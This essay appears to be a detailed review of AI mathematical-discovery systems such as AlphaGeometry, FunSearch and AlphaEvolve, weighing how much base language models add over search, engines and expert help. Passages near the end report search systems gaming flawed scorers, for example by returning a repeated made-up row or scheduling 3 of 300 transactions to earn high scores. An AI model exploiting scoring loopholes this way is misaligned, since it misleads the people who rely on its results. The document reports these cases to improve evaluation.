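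Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved ten of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran it and solved 15, although their software could not express four of the 30. Fourteen of the 15 took less than five seconds each on a laptop. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21, between the averages for bronze and silver medalists. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had missed.

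This complicates any estimate of the crossing time. The average Olympiad contestant solves 15.2 of the 30 problems, and Wu's method solves almost exactly as many. If 1980s computers could have run Wu's method on these problems, AI reached the average contestant's level decades before AlphaGeometry, and progress from there to gold-medal level was slow. Nobody seems to have tested this. Even the 2024 laptop ran out of memory on the problems that Wu's method failed to solve, so older machines would probably have solved fewer.

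The most damaging comparison for the language model came in December 2025. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a faster engine and added points at random, which solved 25 of the 30 problems on ordinary processors without a neural network. They then replaced most of the random choices with a search for coincidences in the diagram's computed coordinates, such as three lines meeting at one point or a midpoint lying on a circle. Adding points at these places raised the score to 28. They also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs assumed without justification that three points lie on a line, which would lower its score to 24.

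| Solver without a language model | Solved out of 30 | AlphaGeometry's lead, at its published 25 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 | 11 |
| The same engine with hand-written rules | 18 | 7 |
| The same engine with Wu's method | 21 | 4 |
| A faster engine with random points | 25 | 0 |
| A faster engine with points at coincidences | 28 | −3 |

In *GenesisGeo*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) partly confirmed this result. They could not get Duan and colleagues' code, so they wrote their own version of the coincidence rules. It solved 25 problems with AlphaGeometry 2's engine and 26 with their own. Adding a 2-billion-parameter model that also took the diagram as input raised the score to 29.

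### How much the language model was worth

The first AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems with its language model and 14 without it, so the model contributed a lot to that system. But much cruder methods could do the same job once the engine was fast enough. AlphaGeometry's engine took 43 seconds per problem on average, compared with under two seconds for the engine that Duan and colleagues built. Good guesses matter much less when a program has time to check thousands of bad ones than when each check takes most of a minute.

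AlphaGeometry 2 also relied heavily on making many guesses. Its full system solved 26 problems in the larger set that the engine could not solve alone. With only the language model's most likely suggestion and no search, it solved two of those 26, and with 32 varied suggestions it solved nine. On the smaller set, the full system solved all 30 problems, five more than Zhu and colleagues solved by combining the same engine with coincidence rules. That difference is a rough estimate of what the language models and elaborate search together added.

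Learned guidance may matter more on harder problems. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) describes another neural solver, TongGeometry, and credits a learned estimate of progress with solving the two hardest of the 30 problems. But Duan and colleagues solved one of those two, Problem 6 from 2008, by adding just two points. The 30 problems are fairly easy for Olympiad geometry, averaging 2.85 on a difficulty scale from 1 to 7.

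Duan and colleagues therefore assembled a larger set of 409 problems, of which their program solved 287. It solved only two of the 22 hardest, so a better way of choosing points could still help considerably. AlphaGeometry solved 177 of the 409 and none of the hardest, but with a much smaller search than its developers had used. Zhu and colleagues ran it on almost the same set with a wider but shallower search, and it solved only 112. Neither score is therefore a reliable measure of AlphaGeometry at full strength. Their own solver solved 270 problems with coincidence rules and 278 with a language model, though they warn that the two search budgets are not directly comparable. Nobody outside Google DeepMind can run the full AlphaGeometry 2 on this set, because the company has not released its models.

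### The clearest specialist of the four

Moving AlphaGeometry to a new subject would require much more than the scoring program that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve need. Trinh and colleagues say it would take a formal version of the subject's objects, a generator of random problems, a symbolic engine and a way of tracing the engine's proofs backwards. They acknowledge that building a powerful engine takes deep expertise in the subject.

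Such systems are narrow even within geometry. *Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2026) points out that most Olympiad-level solvers use a notation that cannot distinguish an angle from its supplement, such as 60° from 120°. This notation is convenient for some competition proofs but poorly suited to the calculations common in school textbooks. Sinha and colleagues compare Olympiad geometry to a chess endgame, "fixed with little wiggle room".

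The solvers without neural networks reproduce most of AlphaGeometry's score, which further strengthens the case that it is a specialist system. The score is therefore very weak evidence about what language models can do, and AlphaGeometry's results should be grouped with those of chess programs.

The best evidence mostly counts against one possible defense of the generalist view, that AlphaGeometry 2 moved toward general models. Chervonyi and colleagues took a 3.3-billion-parameter Gemini model that had already been trained on mathematics and trained it further on their geometry data. It started out ahead of a model of the same size trained from scratch, but the two had converged after 200 billion tokens, and they solved about the same number of Olympiad problems. This is close to the experiment that the commenter on Grace's post wanted, because it held the specific training fixed and varied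 the general training. The general training made almost no difference, except that the two models suggested slightly different points and so did better together than either did alone.

Gemini was more useful for translating problems from English into the system's formal language. It correctly translated 33 of the 44 problems that the language could express, and in 2025 the system solved that year's Olympiad geometry problem from the English text in 20 seconds. This removes some of the human help that Marcus had complained about, but the part of the system that finds the proof is as specialized as before.

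The reply works better for later systems by other developers. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, connected a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters to a geometry engine. The model reasons in ordinary language, suggests points and intermediate claims, and uses the engine's responses to decide what to try next, for up to 200 steps. It solved 44 of the 50 problems, two more than AlphaGeometry 2, after training on 13,000 geometry examples instead of 300 million. General training probably helped here, because so few examples could not have made up for its absence. The system still needed the geometry engine and up to 256 attempts at each problem.

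By August 2026, a general model could prove at least one Olympiad geometry problem in Lean instead of a custom geometry language. *MechGeo* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Sol, using a scaffold built for geometry, proved that year's Olympiad geometry problem in 82 minutes, after Claude Opus 4.8 had helped translate it. When Trinh and colleagues published their results in January 2024, their best result with a general model was one problem more than their engine solved alone.

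## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: how they work and what a stronger model adds

Unlike AlphaGeometry, whose language model was trained only on geometry, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use language models that were not trained on the target problem, so their results could be evidence about general models. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the model contributes to the results. The most direct way to find out is to swap in a stronger or weaker model and see what changes.

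### How FunSearch looks for a program

FunSearch's best-known result is about cap sets. A cap set is a collection of equal-length strings of the digits 0, 1 and 2 in which no three strings have digits that sum to 0, 3 or 6 in every position. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given string length. For strings of two digits, the largest contains 4 of the 9 possible strings, and mathematicians know the exact answer only for strings of up to six digits. For eight digits there are 6,561 possible strings, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would face around 3¹⁶⁰⁰ possibilities.

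FunSearch searches for a program that builds the collection, rather than for the collection itself. People write a skeleton, a short program that starts with an empty collection and keeps adding the highest-priority string that doesn't break the rule. The language model writes the only missing part, the function that gives each string its priority. Any priority function produces a valid cap set, so a bad one only makes the set smaller.

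Even a function that gives every string the same priority can produce a fairly large set if the skeleton goes through the strings in counting order. With two digits, it picks 00, 01, 10 and 11, which is the best possible result. With eight digits, it picks all 256 strings made of 0s and 1s, compared with the record of 496 before FunSearch.

From a starting point like this, the system repeats a loop:

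1. It picks one of several separate populations of programs, and then two programs from that population, favoring high scores and short code.
2. It shows the language model both programs, labelled version 0 and version 1 in order of score, followed by an empty version 2 for the model to fill in.
3. It runs the new function inside the skeleton and scores it by the size of the cap set.
4. It discards the function if it crashes or runs too long, and otherwise adds it to the same population.
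5. Every four hours it deletes the worse half of the populations and restarts each of them from the best program in a surviving one.

The separate populations, which the developers call islands, are meant to keep the programs varied. If every program descended from one early success, the model's prompts would contain variations on a single idea, and it would mostly write more of them.

Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have identical scores on every test. It picks group i, with score sᵢ, with probability

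$$P_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where T is a "temperature" that controls how strongly the choice favors high scores. With two groups scoring 500 and 496, a temperature of 4 makes the better group about 2.7 times as likely to be picked, and a temperature of 1 makes it about 55 times as likely. The temperature falls as an island fills up and then jumps back, so each island alternates between trying a wide range of programs and concentrating on its best ones.

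### Four successes in 140 runs

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 strings, 16 more than the previous record. Only 4 of 140 runs reached that size, even with a scoring program to catch every mistake. The results in the paper took on the order of a million samples from the model.

Other problems were easier, such as improving the lower bound on the cap set capacity, which measures how fast the largest cap set grows as the strings get longer. Mathematicians derive this bound from "admissible sets", which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2202, and all 15 runs on admissible sets beat the old figure. People helped by reading one of the winning programs, noticing that it treated the twelve digit positions as four groups of three, and having FunSearch look only for sets with that kind of symmetry. This let it handle much longer strings.

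The comparison of language models used one of these problems, an admissible set with 3,003 members. It compared Codey, the Google code-writing model that FunSearch usually uses, with StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, and with a program that made random changes from a list of operations people had written.

| What wrote the new programs | Runs that found the complete set | How the other runs did |
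|---|---|---|
| Codey | 2 of 5 | large but incomplete sets |
| StarCoder | 0 of 5 | still beat the old bound on capacity |
| Random changes | 0 of 5 | at least 240 members short after more than 50 million programs |

The model did something that random changes could not. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tried to tune the random changes to reproduce FunSearch's best programs, but kept finding operations they had to add by hand. Still, the random changes did better than the researchers had expected, which they credit to the skeleton and the evolutionary search.

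The difference between Codey and StarCoder is much less certain. If the two models were equally good and two of the ten runs succeeded, both successes would come from Codey by chance about 22% of the time.

Removing or reducing other parts of FunSearch hurt results at least as much as changing the model. It never found the complete set in five runs without the skeleton, five without evolution or five with a single island. When the prompt included one earlier program instead of two, it found the set in one of five runs.

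The published test does not show that FunSearch got "no benefit from larger" models, because it compares two models from different developers and so does not isolate the effect of size. Romera-Paredes and colleagues claim only that the results were "not too sensitive to the exact choice of LLM", provided the model had seen enough code. They chose a fast model over a better one because they needed so many samples. They also thought the model made little use of information about the problem, and described it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". If that is right, FunSearch needed programming competence more than mathematical ability from its model, and Codey was already competent enough at writing functions of the length FunSearch used.

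### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve keeps FunSearch's loop but gives the model much more to do. A user supplies a scoring program and a complete starting program, which can be trivial, and marks the blocks of code that the system may change. The model receives several earlier programs with their scores and any background the user has added, such as equations or a research paper. It replies with edits, each specifying a piece of existing code and its replacement. One reply can change several distant parts of a program hundreds of lines long.

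Novikov and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster model, to produce most of the candidates and Gemini 2.0 Pro to contribute occasional better ones. They also had the language model write and improve its own instructions.

AlphaEvolve's archive of past programs combines FunSearch's islands with MAP-Elites, which groups programs by their characteristics and keeps the best in each group. A mediocre program can stay in the archive if it is unlike the others, and the model may later use an idea from it to write a better one.

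AlphaEvolve first runs new programs on small or easy tests, and only those that do well move on to harder ones. Since most bad programs fail early, it can spend around 100 hours of computing on a promising one, whereas FunSearch had to score each program within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve also needs only thousands of samples from its language models, while FunSearch used millions.

On most mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for solutions. It gives each program the best solution found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it, then scores the program by the quality of the solution it ends with. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates. The programs that score best early on tend to make large improvements to poor solutions, while later ones fine-tune good solutions.

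The scoring program can be almost anything that returns a number. For Google's data centres, it was a simulator, and AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs to machines now recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise sit idle. For the code that trains Gemini, the scoring program measured running time on real chips, and AlphaEvolve made one important routine 23% faster.

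AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on about 75% of the more than 50 mathematical problems, improved on it in about 20%, and fell short in about 5%. Many of the matched solutions are probably optimal already, so the 75% may understate its ability. But two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested most of the problems on which it set records and advised on how to present them to the system, so the list was not a random sample of mathematics.

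Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on matrix multiplication, removing one thing at a time:

- the evolution, so that the model saw the same starting program every time;
- the background information in the prompt;
- the step in which the model improves its own instructions;
- the freedom to edit the whole program, leaving only one function to change;
- the mix of models, leaving a single small one.

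Every removal made the results significantly worse. The paper shows this only as curves averaged over three runs and gives no numbers, so readers cannot tell whether the stronger model helped more than the evolution or the background information. The researchers did not repeat the small-model test on their second problem, kissing numbers (how many equal spheres can touch another one). The test also removed both the stronger model and the variety that comes from using more than one model.

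### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

Matrix multiplication is a good problem for comparing methods because people, a specialist system and AlphaEvolve have all worked on it. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, by adding some entries before multiplying. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the usual method.

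Savings on small matrices compound on larger ones because the same scheme can be applied recursively to blocks of any size. A scheme that uses r multiplications for 4×4 matrices can multiply n×n matrices in about n^(log₄ r) operations. The exponent is 2.807 for 49 multiplications and 2.792 for 48. For matrices with 4,096 rows, using 48 instead of 49 at every level of recursion would save about 12% of the multiplications.

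Any scheme of this kind corresponds to a way of writing a particular three-dimensional array of numbers as a sum of simple pieces, one for each multiplication. In 2022 Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor turned the search for such a sum into a single-player game for AlphaZero's method. The position is the array, each move subtracts one simple piece, and the player tries to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible.

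AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic modulo 2, in which 1 + 1 = 0. In that arithmetic, a scheme's results can be off by any even number and still count as correct, so the scheme generally fails on ordinary numbers.

AlphaEvolve began with a standard program that gradually adjusts the numbers in the pieces until their sum is close to the array. Over 15 rounds of edits, the Gemini models rewrote how that program starts, how it adjusts the numbers and how it measures error. They added random noise and a penalty that pushes the numbers towards whole or half numbers, so that rounding them at the end gives an exact scheme. AlphaEvolve found a scheme that multiplies 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, and better schemes for 13 other sizes. For 3×3 and 5×5 matrices, it only matched the existing records of 23 and 93.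 The 4×4 result came from a simple starting program, but for some other sizes people got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program.

| Scheme for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | Works for |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook method | 64 | all numbers |
| Strassen's method applied twice (1969) | 49 | all numbers |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | arithmetic modulo 2 only |
| AlphaEvolve (May 2025) | 48 | complex numbers, and so real ones too |
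| Later schemes (from June 2025) | 48 | ordinary numbers, without complex arithmetic |

Novikov and colleagues note that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications existed before AlphaEvolve, but those don't work on blocks and so can't speed up the multiplication of larger matrices. AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, which turned out to be unnecessary. About a month after AlphaEvolve was announced, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gave a method without them. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, give a version with smaller rounding errors that works in any number system that allows division by two.

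AlphaEvolve is more general than AlphaTensor because it also schedules data centres, while AlphaTensor plays a single game. But their results for multiplying 4×4 matrices solve different problems, since AlphaTensor's 47 multiplications are for arithmetic modulo 2 and AlphaEvolve's 48 are for complex-valued matrices. The comparison is also little evidence about base models, because AlphaTensor had no language model.

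### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The exponent of matrix multiplication, usually written ω, is the power of n in the number of operations that the best possible method needs to multiply very large n×n matrices. Strassen's method showed that ω is at most 2.81, and it cannot be below 2 because the answer has n² entries. For about 40 years, every improvement used one family of techniques, the laser method. Its recent form turns the search for a better bound into an optimization problem in which any valid solution proves a bound.

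Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the bound on the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. The researchers first rewrote the problem to run on graphics chips, which let them adjust 7 million numbers instead of about 25,000, and designed a new optimization program for it. These changes alone lowered the bound by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved the program, using about five hours of computing per candidate, and brought the total reduction to 0.000162, of which it contributed about 40%.

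Even that may give the language models too much credit. Each new program started from the best solution its parent had found, so the optimization also had far longer to run. Dupont and colleagues don't report how well their own program would have done with the same extra time.

| Bound on ω | What produced it |
|---|---|
| 2.371339 | people, with standard optimization software |
| about 2.371242 | people, with a new optimization program |
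| 2.371177 (August 2026) | the same program after AlphaEvolve's changes |
| 2.371160 (October 2026) | a numerical method tailored to the problem |
| 2.25 (October 2026) | an internal OpenAI model |

The fourth row comes from *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026). Zadeh used only 212,820 adjustable numbers and focused on the places where the optimization tended to stall. This more specialized approach improved slightly on AlphaEvolve's result from two months earlier.

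On October 2, OpenAI proved that the matrix multiplication exponent ω is at most 9/4 for complex numbers, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). Getting from 2.371177 to 2.25 would have taken about 750 improvements the size of August's. On November 24, the company released a preprint arguing that ω is exactly 9/4 for every number system. It says it has formalized the exact value in Lean, though only for methods that never divide. Human mathematicians have since found their own proofs of the upper bound, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the bound and gives a concrete method. At the end of November, Maier knew of no independent check of the exact value.

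Dupont and colleagues had written that larger gains would probably need new mathematical ideas, and OpenAI's proof supplied one through polynomial multiplication. AlphaEvolve was improving a program inside the laser method, where only small gains were possible, and nobody had given it the wider problem, so the comparison doesn't show that a strong general model beats a hybrid. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports only that the October bound came from an unnamed internal model, so it is unclear how much scaffolding the model had.

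### Cheap models, strong models and experts

The most informative tests of AlphaEvolve's base model are in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025). Across 67 problems, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and found a better one in several.

One experiment compared a strong model with a much smaller one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. The test problem, on autocorrelation inequalities, asks how flat a certain average of a function can be. In 50 runs with the cheap model and 20 with the strong one, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls to make the same progress. It was still between 7 and 15 times cheaper overall, and it beat the published record for a few dollars.

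The gap in the number of calls tended to be wider on harder problems, and on one problem the cheap model never matched the stronger one. That problem was to find small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a collection of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the collection. The cheap model could not produce the most elaborate constructions.

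Price per token also leaves out the cost of evaluating programs. Each call produces a program that runs for a fixed time, so doubling the number of calls doubles the computing needed for evaluation. This hardly matters if each program runs for 100 seconds, but if each runs for five hours on a GPU, as in the work on the exponent, a stronger model that halves the number of calls could easily be cheaper.

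Runs that used only high-end models sometimes did worse than runs that also used a cheap model occasionally. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's ideas are worse on average but different, and that the search benefits from the variety. This is a reason to doubt that a hybrid's score rises smoothly with the quality of its base model.

AlphaEvolve always did much better when used by someone who knew the subject. In one experiment, it searched for two-dimensional Nikodym sets in a grid of q × q points, where q is the square of a prime. Without hints, it found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, without saying how. It immediately found sets that left out roughly that many, and eventually matched the best known result to leading order. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, this raises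 the number of points left out from about 94,000 to about a million.

With one sentence from an expert and the same base model, the system found a better construction than it had found alone. The models could evidently write this construction but lacked a reason to keep searching for it. A stronger model might or might not supply that reason itself.

Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours, but the researchers say they got better at instructing the system with practice. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Some of that effort goes into closing loopholes in the scoring program. For example, when a program checked a condition only at sample points, AlphaEvolve could find a "solution" that violated the condition between those points.

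Work on Kakeya sets, which are collections of points that contain a line in every direction, combined three different kinds of system. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a new construction, Gemini Deep Think proved a formula for its size, and AlphaProof translated that proof into Lean. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve and Deep Think also produced a construction and a proof, but the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so people checked it by hand.

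Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding results "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had found time to look for, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

### The missing comparison

A better base model seems to help AlphaEvolve, and to help more on harder problems. The evidence is one curve without numerical values, one easy problem with dozens of runs, and one hard problem on which the cheap model fell short. For FunSearch, the evidence is one comparison of two models with five runs each. This is not enough to determine how much of a record result is due to the base model.

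Comparing FunSearch with AlphaEvolve can't show how much a stronger model adds, because Google DeepMind also changed the length of the programs, the information in the prompt and the time allowed for scoring. AlphaEvolve may benefit from stronger models simply because it gives them more to do, with whole programs to redesign and research papers to read.

It would help to run the fair test described earlier, in which the search and a simple loop get equal budgets, on a series of models from weak to strong. The budgets would include scoring.

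Such a test needs many runs, because the most impressive results are rare. FunSearch's cap set record turned up in about 3% of runs. If a stronger model doubled that rate, researchers would need roughly 800 runs with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that an admissible-set run costs $800 to $1,400, so at that price the comparison would cost well over a million dollars. Comparing average scores would be far cheaper, because they vary less than the number of records.

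Access is another obstacle. Peran, Hobor and colleagues (*Large Language Models as Optimizers*, 2026) point out that AlphaEvolve's results in Google's own infrastructure are "entirely inaccessible to independent researchers", and they want developers to report the whole spread of their results instead of only the best one. Outsiders can experiment with open imitations such as *CodeEvolve*, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. But only Google DeepMind can run AlphaEvolve itself with each generation of Gemini and publish the scores.

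## Controlled tests of elaborate search against plain sampling

The archives and selection rules in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve add very little if the same language model does as well without them by answering the same question a few thousand times. Several groups ran versions of this comparison in 2026, using the same models and similar budgets for both methods.

### Twenty dollars a problem

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve's technical paper. They used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system with a similar design, because AlphaEvolve's code is not public. ShinkaEvolve keeps several islands of programs, rejects candidates too similar to old ones and switches between language models. All the methods used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20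 per problem.

- Independent sampling gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the same prompt up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program.
- Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, then for 20 more with three of the earlier ones in the prompt, and starts afresh after ten rounds. It picks the three at random from the programs that ran without errors, so high scorers get no preference.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve, as published | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
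|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
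| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

On the other three problems, the methods tied or nearly tied. Across all nine problems, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and tied it on two, while sequential sampling beat it on four and tied it on two.

The comparison seems reasonably fair to ShinkaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues tuned some of its settings because it was not competitive with the defaults, and one of its developers helped with the runs. But they had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and single runs are unreliable. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud servers, EvoX ranked last by expected score from one run but first by best score from forty. The "six of nine" result could therefore easily have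 been four or eight.

### Rewriting the problem

One of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the same function as a mixture of waves. Under certain conditions, the two cannot both become permanently non-negative too close to zero. The task is to find a function that gets as close as possible, which gives an upper bound on a constant. AlphaEvolve used an existing formulation that builds the function from four terms,

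$$f(x)=\sum_{n=0}^{3}\alpha_n H_{4n}\!\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x\right)e^{-\pi x^2},$$

where each H is a fixed polynomial and the search only chooses the weights α. The best bound had been 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all lowered it to 0.3521 and got no further.

Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms instead of four and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3482, so the choice of search method made no difference. The new formulation improved the result about twenty times as much as searching had under the old one.

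Restricting a problem had the opposite effect. Good circle packings include circles with a radius of about 0.13. When the researchers capped the radius at 0.1, all three methods found the same packing, with a score of 2.514.

People chose the better formulation, and the search systems could not have done so, because they treat the scoring program as fixed. But a strong general model might well suggest that formulation if asked, since adding terms to a series is a fairly standard idea.

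Human advice in the prompt can also improve results that are then credited to the search. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as which optimization routines to use. It found its best-known packing in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. The same hints made both simple methods slightly worse, perhaps because they were written to fix ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes.

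### Thirty search procedures

In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested 30 search procedures on 12 model-problem pairs, using 3.1 million samples. Their baseline always edits the best program found so far. They added features to it one at a time until they had rebuilt both OpenEvolve (an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve) and the search part of another system.

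They ran each procedure five times on every combination, and the baseline 30 or 100 times. They then compared the best of a procedure's five runs with the best of five baseline runs drawn at random, and repeated the draw 100,000 times. A procedure won a draw if it beat the baseline on at least seven of the 12 combinations. To check how often luck alone would produce such a record, they pooled the procedure's scores with the baseline's and drew five at random as if they came from a new procedure.

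The best procedure was barely more complicated than the baseline. It edits the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier one 20% of the time, and it won 91% of the draws. A single procedure would do this well by luck about 2.3% of the time, so among the 30 procedures tested, about 0.7 would be expected to. The standard correction for multiple comparisons raises the probability of a result this good by luck from 0.023 to 0.68, so no procedure was reliably better than the baseline. The full OpenEvolve design came last, winning 3% of the draws.

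Five runs per combination may be too few to detect a moderate improvement, and some procedures seemed to help on particular combinations. The models were also small to mid-sized (3 billion to 120 billion parameters), so the ranking might change with a frontier model that can make better use of a long history.

The baseline is itself a search, because it keeps the best program and builds on it. Gupta and colleagues therefore show that elaborate search is no better than simple search, but leave open whether simple search beats independent sampling. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) compared those two directly. Editing the best program so far clearly beat repeated sampling on circle packing. With an open model of 20 billion parameters, it took under five hours to slightly exceed AlphaEvolve's published packing, 2.63598 to 2.63586. On sums and differences of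 sets, it did no better than repeated sampling, and both scored well below AlphaEvolve.

### Equal numbers of programs are not equal budgets

Many earlier comparisons let evolutionary search and independent sampling generate the same number of programs. This favors evolutionary search, because its prompts contain earlier programs and get longer during the run. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found that one program from an evolutionary system uses about as many tokens as six independent samples. They compared three such systems with independent sampling on five tasks, using GPT-5 mini and equal numbers of tokens. Evolutionary search's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons. It was 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle formed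 by any three is as large as possible.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash on three of the tasks, the average advantage was 30%. It reached 59% on the cloud-server task, where there had been almost no advantage with GPT-5 mini. The value of search therefore depends on both the model and the task, in ways no one can yet predict.

Even a 5% gap can be large. On circle packing with GPT-5 mini, evolution's advantage was between 1% and 4%, while AlphaEvolve improved on the previous human record for that problem by 0.07%. A method that is 4% behind has found a decent packing but is far from the record, and the milestones people cite are usually records.

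Some newer papers also report large gains from better search. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) sends about 90% of edits to a small model and calls a larger one only for new approaches. It got the best score on six of seven computer-systems tasks for $4.50 to $12.50 each, while published runs of rivals that used stronger models cost $15 to $30. *SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds written descriptions of each program's strategy to existing systems and reports an average gain of 20.6% on four systems tasks, with three runs per setting. Both papers mainly compare elaborate systems with one another, so they are better evidence that some designs beat others than that search beats sampling.

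### A model that runs its own search

In AgentDiscover, Farahbakhsh and colleagues let the model run the search by giving a coding agent a database of every idea and program tried so far, with their scores and ancestry. The agent chooses what to look up, runs experiments, submits a program and receives a score with a short progress report. When it stalls, or its context becomes too long to reread efficiently, it writes down a lesson and stops, and a new agent continues from the same database. Between sessions, another agent can read the transcripts and write advice on how to search.

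The agent can still use the older methods. For example, it can pick the best program for each idea, roughly as AlphaEvolve's archive does, with a single database query.

AgentDiscover matched or beat every rival on the eleven standard tasks, where all the systems used Claude Opus 4.6 and could submit at most 100 programs. This limit does not make the budgets equal in Oved and colleagues' sense, because AgentDiscover can try things privately before submitting. A better comparison used Claude Opus 5 to speed up a program on a simulated processor, with equal spending on the model. AgentDiscover reduced the program to 1,016 cycles for $25 and 960 for $100. The best rival, EvoX, reached 1,098 after $118. CORAL, which also lets agents direct the search, reached only 1,148, so letting agents direct the search is not enough by itself.

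Each of these results comes from a single run, and none of the comparisons includes plain sampling. The results show that a capable model can replace hand-written search rules, but not that it could work without a memory of past attempts.

The work also revealed serious flaws in scoring programs that earlier studies had used. On a task about cleaning up a noisy signal, a program that returned only two numbers scored 0.926, higher than the 0.727 given to the true clean signal. On a task about reordering a table, a program that discarded the table and returned one made-up row repeatedly scored 0.994, compared with 0.737 for the best honest answer. Farahbakhsh and colleagues fixed these flaws and reran the signal-processing comparison.

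Oved and colleagues found a similar flaw in a task about scheduling database transactions. The top program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions. When they required complete schedules, evolution's fivefold advantage shrank to 2%. The more programs a search tries, the more likely it is to find such a loophole, and a system that selects for high scores will then copy it.

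### The problems nobody has retested

None of these groups could rerun AlphaEvolve, so they had to compare against its published scores, which came from an unknown and probably much larger budget, with more expert advice. This matters for the kissing number problem, where AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. The $20 runs found 438 at best, so we can't tell from them whether evolution was necessary for the 593. Gideoni and colleagues note that language models tend to build an arrangement from scratch instead of extending a known one.

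Most of the tasks are also small. The Heilbronn problem has 22 numbers to choose and circle packing has 78, so a program that calls the right standard optimizer can get close to the best result. Several methods then reach the same value, so any advantage from better search doesn't appear in the scores. FunSearch's admissible-set problem was harder, and removing evolution made the results worse.

### Credit for the model, credit for the people

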